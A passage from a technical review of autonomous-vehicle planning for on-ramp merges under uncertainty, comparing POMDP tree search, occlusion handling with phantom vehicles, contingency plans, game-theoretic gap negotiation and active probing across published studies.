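Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested whether this extra work improves driving. In their freeway simulation, the ego vehicle had 1,000 metres to make its three lane changes, with up to ten vehicles around it. Each driver had eight hidden traits. For example, the most timid drivers wanted to travel at 27.8 metres per second with a two-second gap, while the most aggressive wanted 38.9 metres per second and a one-second gap. Every 0.75 seconds, the planner ran 1,000 simulations and chose from up to ten actions.

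The study compared five planners with an omniscient one that was given every driver's hidden traits. All six used the same kind of tree search, so the differences in their performance came from how they treated those traits.

| Planner | Assumption about the other drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal drivers | Everyone has the same average traits | Often reached the lane, with many unsafe situations |
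| No learning | Traits are random and change at every step | Could be very safe, but reached the lane in at most 80% of runs |
| Mean estimate | The particle filter's average estimate is exactly right | Usually better than the two above, but overconfident |
| QMDP | The filter's belief is right, and all uncertainty ends after one step | Better than the mean estimate |
| POMCPOW | The filter's belief is right, and uncertainty can last | As good as QMDP or better |

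A run counted as unsafe if any car braked harder than 4 metres per second squared or drove slower than 15 metres per second. Compared with the two planners that did not estimate traits, POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%.

A planner can look safer simply because it rarely attempts a manoeuvre. To account for this, each planner was run with five different penalties for unsafe situations, with 5,000 simulations per setting, and the planners were compared on their trade-offs between safety and success. Raising the penalty sometimes led to more unsafe runs for the planners that assumed normal drivers or used the mean estimate. These planners braked hard less often per kilometre, but their caution kept them on the road longer, which gave more chances for something to go wrong. A cautious merge can have the same problem if it takes longer.

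POMCPOW's advantage over the simpler planners depended on how the drivers' traits were related. When the traits were independent, POMCPOW did significantly better than QMDP, which did significantly better than the mean estimate. When a single level of aggressiveness determined all eight traits, a driver's speed revealed the rest, and all three planners nearly matched the omniscient one. Whether full POMDP planning is worth the computing time therefore depends heavily on how closely real drivers' traits are related.

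For these results, the planner knew the range of traits in the driver population. Sunberg and Kochenderfer then tested it with wrong assumptions about the drivers. Performance fell significantly when drivers varied twice as much as the planner expected, for example with time gaps from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds instead of 1 to 2. It fell little when drivers varied less than expected, and only modestly when the planner was wrong about how traits were related. They recommend starting with a range of drivers that is too wide rather than too narrow.

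Even the drivers in the wider population were simulated and followed simple rules for acceleration and lane changes. Their traits stayed the same throughout, and they never changed their decisions about yielding.

### Merging with fitted and learned driver models

The driver model matters as much as the search. In *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) simulated a lane change into a gap between two cars, where the rear driver would either yield or not. They fitted a driver model to drone recordings of ramp merges, including 115 in which the merging car got in ahead and 75 in which it had to drop behind.

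The ego vehicle merged successfully in 497 of 500 simulated trials when it planned with the fitted model, and in 437 when it used a standard Intelligent Driver Model with parameters from earlier papers. However, the simulated drivers also followed the fitted model, so the comparison mostly shows how much less often a planner succeeds when its driver model is wrong.

Li and colleagues also ran the planner in 200 recorded merging scenes, and its path was collision-free in 190. The recorded cars could not react to the ego vehicle, whereas real drivers might have braked and avoided some of the ten collisions. But some of the recorded drivers may have been making room for the car that the ego vehicle replaced, which would have made the task easier.

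Their planner treats a driver as certain to yield once the estimated probability of yielding passes 85%, so its calculation leaves out the chance that the driver won't. With the costs in the worked decision, merging at 85% would cost 15 on average, more than giving up.

In 2023, *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* used neural networks to estimate drivers' traits and predict their reactions. Its planner chooses among manoeuvres, such as merging or giving way, and continues each one until it is complete. Its search tree can therefore cover a longer period than a tree of the same size built from one-second accelerations.

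The tests used 100 random simulated ramp scenes with four to seven vehicles and position errors of about a metre. With enough search, the planner caused no safety violations, though with only 100 scenes the true rate could be as high as about 3%. A simple rule-based planner also caused none but took the longest to merge. QMDP performed about as well as the full planner, and the paper concludes that actions to gather information gave no significant advantage on average. The worked decision would suggest the same for cars in plain view, but the paper leaves out occlusion, so its result doesn't justify using QMDP when a truck blocks the view.

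In the same tests, a planner that assumed every driver was normal got lower rewards when it ran more than 16 simulations per decision, because the extra simulations used the wrong driver model and reinforced a bad plan.

In another simulated scene, a driver who had been making room turned aggressive after three seconds. The ego vehicle abandoned the merge and braked to a stop near the end of the merging zone. This avoided a collision, but the vehicle would then have to join traffic from a standstill.

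### On-ramp merging on recorded traffic

Kollarčík and Hanzálek (2024), in *POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for On-Ramp Highway Merging*, tested merging at speeds closest to those in the ramp example. They replaced the merging car in recordings of three German motorway entries with their simulated ego vehicle and ran each scene 30 times. The ego vehicle merged without a collision in all 90 runs. In the first scene, it entered at 18 metres per second and changed lanes within 4 seconds. In the other two, it started at about 22 and 20.5 metres per second and took up to 8 seconds. In the third, it could not get ahead of a faster car before the lane ended, so it held its speed and merged after the car had passed.

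The 90 runs covered only three traffic situations. Repeating each one shows that the random search gives consistent results, but the runs provide little evidence about other traffic. In the first situation, the car behind came too close after the merge because its recorded driver was reacting to the original car, which had been further ahead. Kollarčík and Hanzálek leave dense traffic, where the ego vehicle would have to be assertive, to future work.

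The 2026 tests by Mun and colleagues went further, because human participants could react to the merging car.

### Hubmann's planner for narrow gaps

When every gap is too small, the ego vehicle can merge only if another driver makes room. Hubmann's thesis *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2021), written with BMW, models this case for lane changes in congested traffic. Each driver's hidden state is whether they will yield to a merge attempt.

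A willing driver still may not react if the ego vehicle is in the wrong place. Hubmann trained a classifier on recorded lane changes to predict whether a driver will yield, based on the size of the gap and the positions and speeds of the cars. The data had 4,847 points from drivers who yielded and 1,691 from drivers who did not, and the classifier was right 84.3% of the time. In the tree search, the probability that a driver yields depends on the ego vehicle's position, so the planner moves the ego vehicle to where a reaction is likely.

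In one simulation, four cars occupied the next lane. The ego vehicle approached one gap, but the driver behind it did not brake. The planner inferred that he would not yield, slowed down and tried the next gap. After ten seconds, the driver there braked, and the ego vehicle changed lanes about a second later. The same search produced both the choice of gap and the decision to abandon it, without a separate program for either. In a simpler scene with two cars, an open-loop planner with the same initial belief planned from the start to merge behind both.

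The simulated drivers followed different rules from the planner's driver model, which makes the test somewhat harder than most of those above. But it was a demonstration, with no success rate over many runs. The model also assumes that measurements are exact and that other drivers stay in their lanes, and both assumptions could fail in the ramp scene.

### Large occlusions

Hubmann extended the planner to hidden cars at intersections. It places one phantom vehicle of unlimited length at the edge of the view in each hidden lane. The phantom stands for any number of cars and travels at 130% of the speed limit. During the search, the planner also simulates how the view changes as the ego vehicle moves. If a step would reveal $u$ metres of lane, and hidden lanes contain one car every $L$ metres on average, a phantom comes into view with probability $u/L$. In the experiments, $L$ was 100 metres,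 so revealing 20 metres gave a 20% chance of finding a car.

A planner that accounts for future observations can keep driving if it predicts that the car will see enough before the last point where it could stop. A simpler planner that uses only the current view brakes as soon as that view is too short.

Hubmann compared the POMDP planner with the simpler one at a simulated junction where a house hid the crossing road. Each planner drove eight versions of the scene 50 times each, one version without another car and seven with the hidden car in different places. The POMDP planner took 12.1 seconds on average, the simpler planner 14.2, and an omniscient planner 11.5. Hubmann reports that the simpler planner was 30% slower on average, but the times listed in the thesis give about 18%. The POMDP planner took 10.7 seconds instead of 16.2 in one version but was no faster in another.

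The POMDP planner saved about two seconds in one of the eight versions of the left turn where a moving car hid oncoming traffic. In the other seven, the two planners finished within about 0.3 seconds of each other because the car soon drove out of the way. A truck beside a ramp can block the view for much longer, so these results do not show how much time the planner would save there.

The assumption that a phantom car drives straight out of a blind area also fits a junction better than a merge, where the hidden car may keep pace with the truck.

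### Phantom pedestrians and places where people cross

Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues, in *Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner*, added phantom pedestrians and made the chance of an appearance depend on the place. For a risky spot such as a crosswalk or bus stop, at a distance $d$ from where the phantom would start, the probability is

$$P = \min\left(K\,\frac{D-d}{D} + \frac{u}{L},\ 1\right)$$

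$K$ is the extra probability at the spot, and the extra falls to zero at a distance $D$. The rest of the probability follows the same $u/L$ rule, with a separate $L$ for the spacing between hidden road users. If $K$ is 0.3 and a step reveals 5 metres where $L$ is 50, the chance that a road user appears is 40% at the crosswalk and 10% far from it.

The three simulated scenes were a crosswalk behind a parked car, a bus stop with a pedestrian in front of the bus, and a left turn with a truck blocking the view. A planner that always expected a phantom road user to emerge stood still at the crosswalk and the bus stop. A planner that used probabilities instead crept forward, let the pedestrians pass and drove on. In the left turn, the worst-case planner was merely more cautious than the probabilistic one. All the scenes used town speeds, and none involved a merge.

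The collision penalties, as well as the probabilities, made the planner less cautious. Zhang and colleagues set the penalty for hitting a real road user at 100,000 and for hitting a phantom at 10,000. If the estimated probabilities are right, the lower penalty makes the planner accept ten times as much risk of hitting a hidden road user as of hitting a visible one.

### Crashes that the search never samples

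A tree search accounts only for the crashes it simulates. Suppose that one hidden state in 1,000 leads to a crash if the ego vehicle merges, and that the planner simulates merging 100 times. There is a 90% chance that none of these simulations includes a crash, in which case merging appears free of risk. If a crash carries a penalty of 1,000,000, the true average penalty is 1,000, but the estimate from 100 simulations is either zero or at least 10,000.

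Ten thousand simulations of the merge would almost certainly include the crash, but only if the model allows it. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulations, every driver braked in time, and the planner discarded any action that would lead to a crash. They measured hard braking instead of crashes and expected a real car to have a separate system for preventing collisions.

The learned model from 2023 was trained on data with no collisions, so it predicted harmless outcomes for dangerous moves, such as pulling in just in front of a fast car. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* therefore penalizes the ego vehicle for getting into such situations at all. The penalty applies if the car behind would hit it within 3.3 seconds at their current speeds, or is less than 1.3 seconds behind.

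### How the weights set the accepted risk

The reward weights determine how much collision risk a planner will trade for time. Li and colleagues set the penalty at 1,000,000 for a collision and 10,000 for each one-second step in the wrong lane. If nothing else differs, their planner will choose to reach the target lane one second sooner as long as this raises the probability of a collision by less than 1 percentage point. Hubmann used the same collision penalty but only 600 for each second in the wrong lane, which lowers the limit to 0.06 percentage points.

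Both figures depend on the planner's own probability estimates, so they are not measured crash rates. But a 17-fold difference between two planners with nearly the same reward function shows how much the weights matter. Li and colleagues adjusted their weights until the planner worked well in practice, and Zhang and colleagues chose theirs by running simulations. Neither group started from a predetermined acceptable level of risk.

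### Eight seconds of ramp

The planner also has to finish its search while the merge is still possible. In the 2023 tests with the learned model, one simulation took about 200 milliseconds on a desktop processor. The example scenes used 150 simulations per decision, so each decision took about 30 seconds, nearly four times as long as the ego vehicle has on the ramp.

Other planners were much faster. Kollarčík and Hanzálek ran 10,000 simulations per decision, which they describe as fast enough for real-time use on a laptop, though they did not study this closely. Hubmann gave the planner two seconds to produce one detailed example of a policy. At 25 metres per second, a car covers 50 metres in that time, a quarter of the ramp's length.

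Several shortcuts make better use of the planning time. Both planners use the Adaptive Belief Tree algorithm, which can keep the parts of the tree that still apply after each real measurement. For rollouts, Hubmann replaced random driving with a short search for a good path, so that new branches start with a realistic value. Zhang and colleagues used half-second steps for the first two seconds and longer steps after that. Longer steps can miss a collision, because a car that gains 12 metres on another in one step may seem to pass through it, so Zhang and colleagues also checked the paths between steps.

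Considering both unknowns at once makes the search harder. Suppose there is an 18% chance of a car behind the truck, a 10% chance that such a car would be alongside when the ego vehicle moves over, and a 10% chance that its driver would not yield. If these are independent, only 0.18% of the sampled states contain a car that is alongside and does not yield. Kollarčík and Hanzálek's planner has 35 combinations of acceleration and steering to choose from at each step, so if it divided 10,000 simulations equally among them, each first action would get about 286. There would be a 60% chance that none of those 286 included such a car.

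## Branching plans and negotiation over a gap

A tree search samples possible futures, so it can miss a rare danger. A contingency planner instead lists a few cases in advance, such as "the hidden car yields" and "the hidden car takes the gap", and prepares a plan for each. All the plans begin with the same movements because the ego vehicle has to act before it knows which case is true.

### One beginning, two endings

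Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, wrote this as an optimisation problem. Leaving out the other drivers' reactions, it reads:

$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} b(k)\,J_k(u_k) \quad \text{with } u_{1,t} = \dots = u_{K,t} \text{ for all } t < t_b$$

Here $u_k$ is the ego vehicle's sequence of accelerations and steering angles in case $k$, $J_k$ is the cost of that sequence if case $k$ is true, and $b(k)$ is the probability of case $k$. The sequences must be identical until the branching time $t_b$, when it is expected to be known which case is true. The probabilities affect only the costs, so every continuation must avoid a collision in its own case, however unlikely that case is.

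Suppose the ego vehicle has dropped back level with the gap behind the trailer. It is travelling at 25 metres per second and has 150 metres of ramp left, or six seconds at that speed. There is a 70% chance that the hidden car will yield. If it takes the gap instead, the ego vehicle has nowhere else to merge and must stop before the ramp ends. The ego vehicle will learn what the hidden car is doing after two seconds. Its planner minimises the square of the acceleration, added up over time.

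| First two seconds | Cost if the car yields | Cost if it takes the gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed, as if the car will yield | 0 | 78.1 | 23.4 |
| Brake at 0.8 m/s², then branch | 2.6 | 64.3 | 21.1 |
| Brake at 2.1 m/s², as if it will take the gap | 17.4 | 52.1 | 27.8 |

The middle row shows the contingency plan. The ego vehicle slows slightly, then either regains its speed and merges or brakes at 2.7 metres per second squared and stops.

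A single averaged plan weights the costs by the same probabilities but has no branches, so the ego vehicle must make the same movements in both cases. It can't enter a space that may be occupied, so here the averaged plan is the same as the worst-case plan in the last row. The 17.4 in that row applies if the planner recalculates once it is clear that the car is yielding. A planner that assumed the worst throughout would stop on the ramp even when the car was yielding, at a cost of 52.1.

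### When the truth comes late

If the truck hides the other car for longer than expected, the ego vehicle follows the shared beginning of its plans for too long. Suppose it keeps braking gently at 0.8 metres per second squared. If it detects after four seconds that the gap is taken, it has 56 metres left and must brake at 4.2. After five seconds it has 35 metres left and must brake at 6.3, which is an emergency stop. If the planner had allowed for a four-second wait, the vehicle would have braked at about 1.2 from the start and needed only 3.4 afterwards.

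Frequent replanning only partly corrects this, because each new plan may again assume that the truth will be known in two seconds. Choosing the likelier branch at the expected time without new evidence would be worse, because in this example the ego vehicle would move into a gap that has a 30% chance of being taken.

Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time from the planner's predictions. For each case, they feed the other road user's predicted path into Bayes' rule as if the sensors had measured it, and find the first moment when the belief is nearly certain. The branching time is the latest of these moments. With two cases, their threshold corresponds to a probability of about 96%.

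This estimate assumes that measurements keep arriving. If the paths of yielding and unyielding drivers separate after two seconds but the trailer hides the car for four, the planner will make the mistake in the example. To avoid it, the planner would have to check the predicted paths against the visibility map and count only the moments when the car would be in view.

### Tests of branching plans

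In an early test, *PODDP* (Qiu, Zhao and Baker, 2019) simulated a lane change in which the other car was visible and only its driver's type, "nice" or "aggressive", was hidden. Over 1,000 runs, the average cost was 121.3 with a branching plan, 130.3 with a plan for the most likely type and 152.1 with an averaged plan. The starting belief favored an aggressive driver, so the planner that assumed the most likely type slowed down immediately and lost the chance to pass a nice one. When the starting belief was 51% nice instead, that planner did pass the nice driver, but its average cost rose to 143.2.

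Peters and colleagues simulated a pedestrian crossing the road and a highway overtaking manoeuvre in which the car ahead might change lanes. Contingency plans and averaged plans failed in fewer than 1% of runs, while planners that relied on a single forecast failed significantly more often. The contingency plans were also more efficient than the averaged ones. Much of that advantage depended on estimating the branching time, and it shrank when the planner assumed that the uncertainty would end after one 0.2-second step. Nothing blocked the view in these tests, and the simulated people behaved according to the planner's own model.

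On the ramp, the truck driver's intention may become clear well before the hidden driver's. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of problem by giving the plan several branching times, one for each uncertain road user in turn. In 100 simulated encounters with two people crossing a road one after the other, the robot passed both safely and in time in 94% of runs, compared with 66% for a plan with a single branching time. The planner with a single branching time often failed because it committed before the second person's intention was clear, or because it was too cautious. Some of the failures with several branching times were overcautious stops, and in others the solver had not finished reconciling the branches.

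The same study simulated a highway overtaking manoeuvre with four cars whose intentions were uncertain. Each had two possible intentions, giving 16 combinations. The single-branch planner did not complete the manoeuvre in the time allowed. The new planner did, but it typically took 2.14 seconds to compute each plan, during which a car moving at 25 metres per second travels about 53 metres. Again, the planner could see every car.

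The ego vehicle can also lose the gap if it waits to learn the other driver's intentions. In a simulated ramp merge in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), planners that did not seek information merged behind the other car, while one that accelerated briefly to test the driver's reaction merged ahead of it.

### The merge as a game

The examples so far treat the other driver's choice as a fact for the ego vehicle to discover. In a merge, that choice also depends on what the other driver expects the ego vehicle to do. Game theory represents this by assigning each driver a cost for every combination of actions. In the made-up example below, the first number is the ego vehicle's cost and the second is the other driver's.

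| | Other driver yields | Other driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle goes first | 0, 2 | 100, 100 |
| Ego vehicle drops back | 12, 12 | 10, 0 |

There are two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither driver gains by changing only their own action. In one, the ego vehicle goes first and the other driver yields. In the other, the ego vehicle drops back and the other driver holds their speed. If each side expects a different equilibrium, they either collide or both slow down and waste the gap.

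In a Stackelberg game, one driver, the leader, acts first, and the other chooses his best response. Here the leader always gets the equilibrium he prefers. The difficulty on a road is that nobody has assigned the roles.

### Choosing a gap and keeping a way out

*Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2025) presents a planner with two layers. The first layer chooses a gap by solving a game like the one above, but with more actions. The ego vehicle can stay in its lane, aim for the gap ahead of or behind the nearest car in the target lane, or move partway across to see how that car's driver responds. The other driver can assert himself or yield.

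For every pair of actions, the planner simulates the next five seconds and adds up costs for danger, delay, discomfort and distance from the target lane. The simulated driver follows the Intelligent Driver Model but perceives a merging car as further ahead than it is. His perceived distance is

$$d = |\Delta x|\,\beta^{\,2|\Delta y|/w}$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances along and across the road, $w$ is the lane width, and a larger $\beta$ means a less willing driver. With $\beta = 2$, a car that is 20 metres ahead and one full lane over counts as 80 metres ahead, so he hardly reacts. At half a lane it counts as 40 metres, and in his own lane as 20.

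If there are several Nash equilibria, the planner picks the one with the lowest total cost for everyone. In the small example, the ego vehicle would go first, since the total is then 2 instead of 10. The planner accounts for its belief about the other driver's intentions by multiplying his cost for each action by one minus the probability of that action. This makes little difference in the example. Even if the chance of yielding is only 5%, his cost is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 for yielding to a car that goes first and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for holding his speed. The planner still predicts that he will yield, because a rational driver would avoid the collision.

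The second layer reduces the risk of relying on that prediction. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Branch MPC plans a tree of paths, and here each branch represents a different equilibrium that the other driver may be following. The tree branches only once, at the start, and the planner then treats the other driver's choice as known. This is the same optimistic assumption as in QMDP, and it keeps the computation fast, at about one millisecond for the tree and ten for the game.

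Zhang and colleagues tested the planner on 100 recorded ramp merges, each lasting four seconds. When the other cars replayed their recorded movements, the planner had no collisions, but planners that tended to assume cooperation did. When the other cars could react, collision rates fell sharply, and even a planner that always expected them to yield did well. The results depend heavily on how cooperative the simulated traffic is.

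The tests give weaker support for the branching layer itself. Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023) described the planner's predecessor in *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding*. That version used the game without branches and also avoided every collision. Branching mainly increased safety margins, but it slightly slowed progress towards the target lane. In one recorded scene, a driver slowed for a second and then sped up. Both planners abandoned the lane change, but the branching one kept further from his car.

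The planner treats the position of every surrounding car as known and assumes that these cars stay in their lanes. On the ramp, it would not account for a car hidden by the truck or a driver moving over from the far lane.

### Two cars that expect different outcomes

*MPOGames* (So, Drews and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens when drivers expect different equilibria. Two one-tenth-scale cars had to merge into one lane, with ten trials for each combination of planners. A motion-capture system tracked the cars, so the only hidden information was which equilibrium the other car was following.

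When one car expected to go first and the other expected to yield, all ten merges succeeded. When both expected to go first, only two merges succeeded, because one car happened to be much closer to the merge point. This was the only combination that led to collisions. When both expected to yield, none succeeded. Both cars stopped before the merge point, and one eventually moved only because of noise in the system.

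The remedy was to estimate which equilibrium the other car was following. One planner then acted on the more likely equilibrium, while the MPOGames planner weighed both by their probabilities. Both planners succeeded in all ten trials against each type of opponent tested, although a true failure rate of up to about 26% is still consistent with ten successes. The first planner alternated between accelerating and braking whenever the probabilities were near 50%, while MPOGames drove smoothly.

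Stalemates still occur in newer simulations. *Multi-Player, Multi-Strategy Quantum Game Model for Interaction-Aware Decision-Making in Automated Driving* (2026) models drivers' choices with mathematics from quantum computing. It describes merges in which the cars failed to coordinate and the ego vehicle stayed stuck in the merging lane.

### Weighing manoeuvres without a game

A planner can also hedge between manoeuvres without working out what the other driver wants. Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023), in *Decision-theoretic MPC*, combined two manoeuvres, such as driving on and braking, in one calculation:

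$$J = w_A J_A + w_B J_B$$

The weights can be the probabilities that another driver will yield or that an uncertain object exists. The two paths share their first 0.4 or 0.8 seconds. The planner's computing cycle determines this length, whereas the branching time of Peters and colleagues is an estimate of when the uncertainty will be resolved.

Throughout the shared part of the plan, the ego vehicle must also be able to stop in time by braking fully, with a chosen probability. For the 52-metre stop in the earlier motorway example, limiting the risk to 1% adds about 11 metres if the typical errors are 0.5 metres per second in speed and 0.5 metres per second squared in braking. When the view is blocked, the whole distance must fit within the road visible to the sensors.

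Taş and colleagues simulated an object 15 metres ahead that had a 50% chance of being a real car. A conventional planner braked as if it were real, while theirs braked more gently and kept an emergency stop possible. They also tested an automated car on the road at a T-intersection where it had the right of way. A human driver approached in another car as if he would not stop, then braked at the last moment. The automated car slowed early enough that it could still stop, and sped up again once he was clearly yielding. The other car sent its position and speed by radio, so the road test covered uncertain intentions but not occlusion.

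The paper argues that its method extends to highway lane changes but does not test one. On the ramp, full braking is a reasonable fallback only until the ego vehicle changes lanes, because after that it could cause a crash with the car behind.

### Do human drivers play the same game?

There is some evidence that they do. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, cites earlier work by Kita showing that game theory explains human merging better than a fixed minimum gap does. But it also notes that human drivers reason about each other only to a limited extent, and that small changes in the cost weights can switch the predicted behaviour from yielding to aggressive merging. In the small game above, the planner would similarly switch from going first to dropping back if the other driver's cost of yielding to the ego vehicle rose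 from 2 to just over 10.

Some pairs of drivers in Siebinga and colleagues' simulator collided, although two rational drivers who could see each other and agreed on the equilibrium would not have. Recorded traffic contains milder disagreements. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driver who tried to enter one gap but had to fall back into the next because another driver refused to yield. In the paper's test, the simulated car that replaced him aimed for the later gap from the start. This is one selected scene, and the recorded drivers could not react to the simulated car.

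Many simulations don't test whether other drivers would follow the planner's solution, because one calculation controls every car. In *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026), for example, eight cars merge while keeping a safe distance, all following the same solution. This tests whether a computer can solve the game, but a real driver may follow a different solution or none. It is therefore safer to use the game to list the likely outcomes than to predict which one will happen.

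### A player who cannot see the game

A driver behind the trailer who hasn't seen the ego vehicle isn't choosing whether to yield to it. Zheng and colleagues report that most contingency planners do not explicitly assess occlusion. Qiu and Fridovich-Keil's contingency game is an exception.

In the ramp example, a planner could allow for this by assuming that the hidden driver will yield only if he has had a chance to see the ego vehicle. If 70% of drivers are willing to yield but there is only a 40% chance that this one has seen it, the probability that he will yield falls to 28%. The best shared beginning is then to brake at about 1.9 metres per second squared instead of 0.8, almost as hard as in the worst-case plan.

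## Getting more information by moving, probing or radio

A contingency plan works better the sooner the ego vehicle learns which case is true. It can learn sooner by moving to where its sensors see more, or by edging towards a gap to see how a driver responds. Radio messages from other vehicles can also help, without using up any of the ramp.

### Dropping back from the truck

At the start of the ramp scene, the ego vehicle's sensor is level with the front of the truck's cab. Suppose the truck is 16.5 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, and the lanes are 3.5 metres wide. The truck then hides part of the far lane, including a stretch behind the trailer of length

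$$h = a\,\frac{c-n}{n}$$

Here $a$ is how far the sensor is ahead of the trailer's rear end, $n$ is the sideways distance from the sensor to the truck, and $c$ is the sideways distance from the sensor to a car in the far lane. With $n$ = 2.25 metres and $c$ = 6.1 metres, the hidden stretch reaches 28 metres behind the trailer. If the ego vehicle drops back 10 metres, the hidden stretch shrinks to 11 metres. Once the sensor is level with the trailer's rear end, the truck hides none of the far lane behind the trailer.

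The truck still hides about 45 metres of the far lane in total. Dropping back moves this blind stretch forward without shortening it, so the ego vehicle sees more of the traffic that could pull in behind the trailer and less of the traffic that could cut in ahead of the cab. Moving away from the truck within its own lane does shorten the blind stretch, and a shift of half a metre reduces the part behind the trailer from 28 metres to 23. Moving towards the truck makes that part longer.

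Dropping back for a better view uses up ramp. If the truck holds 25 metres per second and the ego vehicle brakes and then accelerates, both at 2 metres per second squared, dropping back 10 metres and matching the truck's speed again takes 4.5 seconds and about 100 metres, half of the ramp. But the ego vehicle has to drop back anyway to enter behind the trailer, so starting early has little downside unless the space ahead of the truck turns out to be the better one.

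Human drivers learn a similar technique for overtaking. Rule 164 of the UK's Highway Code, in *Using the road 159 to 203*, tells them to drop back from a large vehicle so they can see further ahead and its driver can see them in the mirrors. A sensor in the middle of the lane, 10 metres behind a truck, can see the centre of the next lane for only 18 metres beyond the trailer's rear. At 30 metres behind, it can see 54 metres. If it stays at 10 metres but shifts half a metre towards the next lane, it can see 30 metres.

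### An overtaking planner on the road

*Trajectory Optimization and Situational Analysis Framework for Autonomous Overtaking with Visibility Maximization* (Andersen, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner that looks for positions with a better view while using the oncoming lane to pass illegally parked cars on a two-way street. The planner uses model predictive control, with a cost function that includes a reward for the angle at which the sensor can see past the parked car's outer corner.

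When this reward was too large, the simulated car swung out early and abruptly and often had to wait or return to its lane for oncoming traffic, but when it was too small, the car moved out so late that it could no longer abort.

The car commits to overtaking when it has enough time to pass and its sensors show that the first 4 metres of its lane beyond the obstacle are free. Four metres is a typical car's length, so this rules out another car parked directly in front of the obstacle. The planner calculates the available time by assuming that a vehicle just beyond the sensor's range is approaching at the speed limit. A second program keeps computing a path back into the original lane.

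Andersen and colleagues tested the planner in real traffic in Singapore and described three runs. In the first, the car passed a parked car with 0.73 metres to spare. In the second, it waited for oncoming traffic partway through and then finished the manoeuvre. In the third, a pedestrian stepped out while the car was passing several parked cars. The car braked hard, stopped and then continued, but at one point it was only 0.20 metres from a parked car.

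These runs show that the method can work outside a simulator, but they give no success rate. The car still needed a safety driver because Andersen and colleagues found that the planner could get stuck, for example if it detected an obstacle so late that it needed to reverse. Waiting for a better view is also easier on a slow street than on a ramp that is about to end.

*Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions* (2024) describes a newer planner that accounts for every obstruction in range, whereas the paper's version of Andersen's method considers only the nearest approaching vehicle. On the ramp, this difference would matter if a second truck were following the first.

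### Edging towards a gap

Even a clear view of a driver does not reveal whether he will yield, but the ego vehicle can learn more by edging towards the gap. Suppose he is equally likely to be willing or unwilling. If the ego vehicle stays in the middle of its lane, 30% of willing drivers and 20% of unwilling ones might ease off in the next second. Seeing him ease off would then raise the probability that he is willing from 50% to only 60%. If the ego vehicle edges half a metre towards the gap, the figures might be 80% and 10%. Seeing him ease off would then raise the probability to 89%, and seeing him not ease off would lower it to 18%.

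A planner can reward such moves directly. The planner in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* favours actions that it expects to leave less entropy in its belief about the other driver's intentions. Entropy is highest when the belief is spread evenly over the possible intentions and zero when one of them is certain. The planner also limits the average cost of the worst 5% of simulated outcomes, which rules out probes with a small chance of a very bad result even if their average cost is low.

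In 500 simulated lane merges, this planner succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 82% to 92% for three earlier methods. It took 2.0 seconds on average, and the others took 4.7 to 6.8. It also left smaller gaps, averaging 7.6 metres compared with 8.1 to 9.8. The paper attributes the smaller gaps to efficiency and says the limit on bad outcomes kept them safe. However, the simulated drivers always responded predictably to a probe, and the cars travelled at only 7 to 12 metres per second. In dense, very fast traffic, the ego vehicle had little room to probe and sometimes misjudged aggressive drivers and crashed.

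### Predicting a reaction to every candidate move

Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, published a planner in August that has no separate reward for information. It repeats four steps:

1. Sample. The planner makes many random changes to its previous plan, which gives a set of candidate sequences of movements.
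2. Predict. For each candidate, a neural network trained on recorded traffic generates several possible reactions from the surrounding cars. It works step by step, so their next movements depend on what the ego vehicle has done up to that point. Similar candidates share one set of predictions to save time.
3. Score. The planner puts a bell curve around each predicted position, weights it by how likely the network considers that reaction, and calculates the probability of a collision. A candidate's cost $S_i$ depends on this risk and on how far the ego vehicle departs from its route and desired speed.
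4. Average. The planner combines the candidates, with the cheapest counting most, and carries out the first movement of the result.

The weight of each candidate in the last step is

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{S_i - S_{\min}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the lowest cost and $\beta$ sets how strongly the planner prefers cheap candidates. With $\beta = 5$, a candidate that costs 10 more than the best one gets about 14% of its weight.

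Mustafa and colleagues argue that this process leads to probing by itself. The collision risk is higher for a passive candidate that leaves it unclear whether a driver will yield, because the driver's predicted positions are spread out. The risk falls if an assertive candidate draws a clear yielding response, which narrows the predictions.

This argument works when the assertive move persuades the driver to yield, but less well when it only reveals what he had already decided. Each candidate is a fixed sequence, as in open-loop planning, so its evaluation cannot include the benefit of backing out if he refuses. But the planner replans after every step, so it can still use what his reaction reveals after observing it.

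The tests used a city driving simulator, with 20 runs per scene and drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. The four comparison planners used the same neural network and sampling method, so differences in their results reflect how each planner uses its predictions.

| How the planner predicts other cars | Merges completed, adjacent lane | Collisions, on-ramp | Time to merge, on-ramp |
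|---|---|---|---|
| Several reactions to each candidate (full planner) | 75% | 0% | 8.3 s |
| Several forecasts that ignore the ego vehicle's plan | 37.5% | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Reactions to the previous plan only | 56.25% | 25% | 7.8 s |
| Only the likeliest reaction to each candidate | 62.5% | 20% | 7.5 s |
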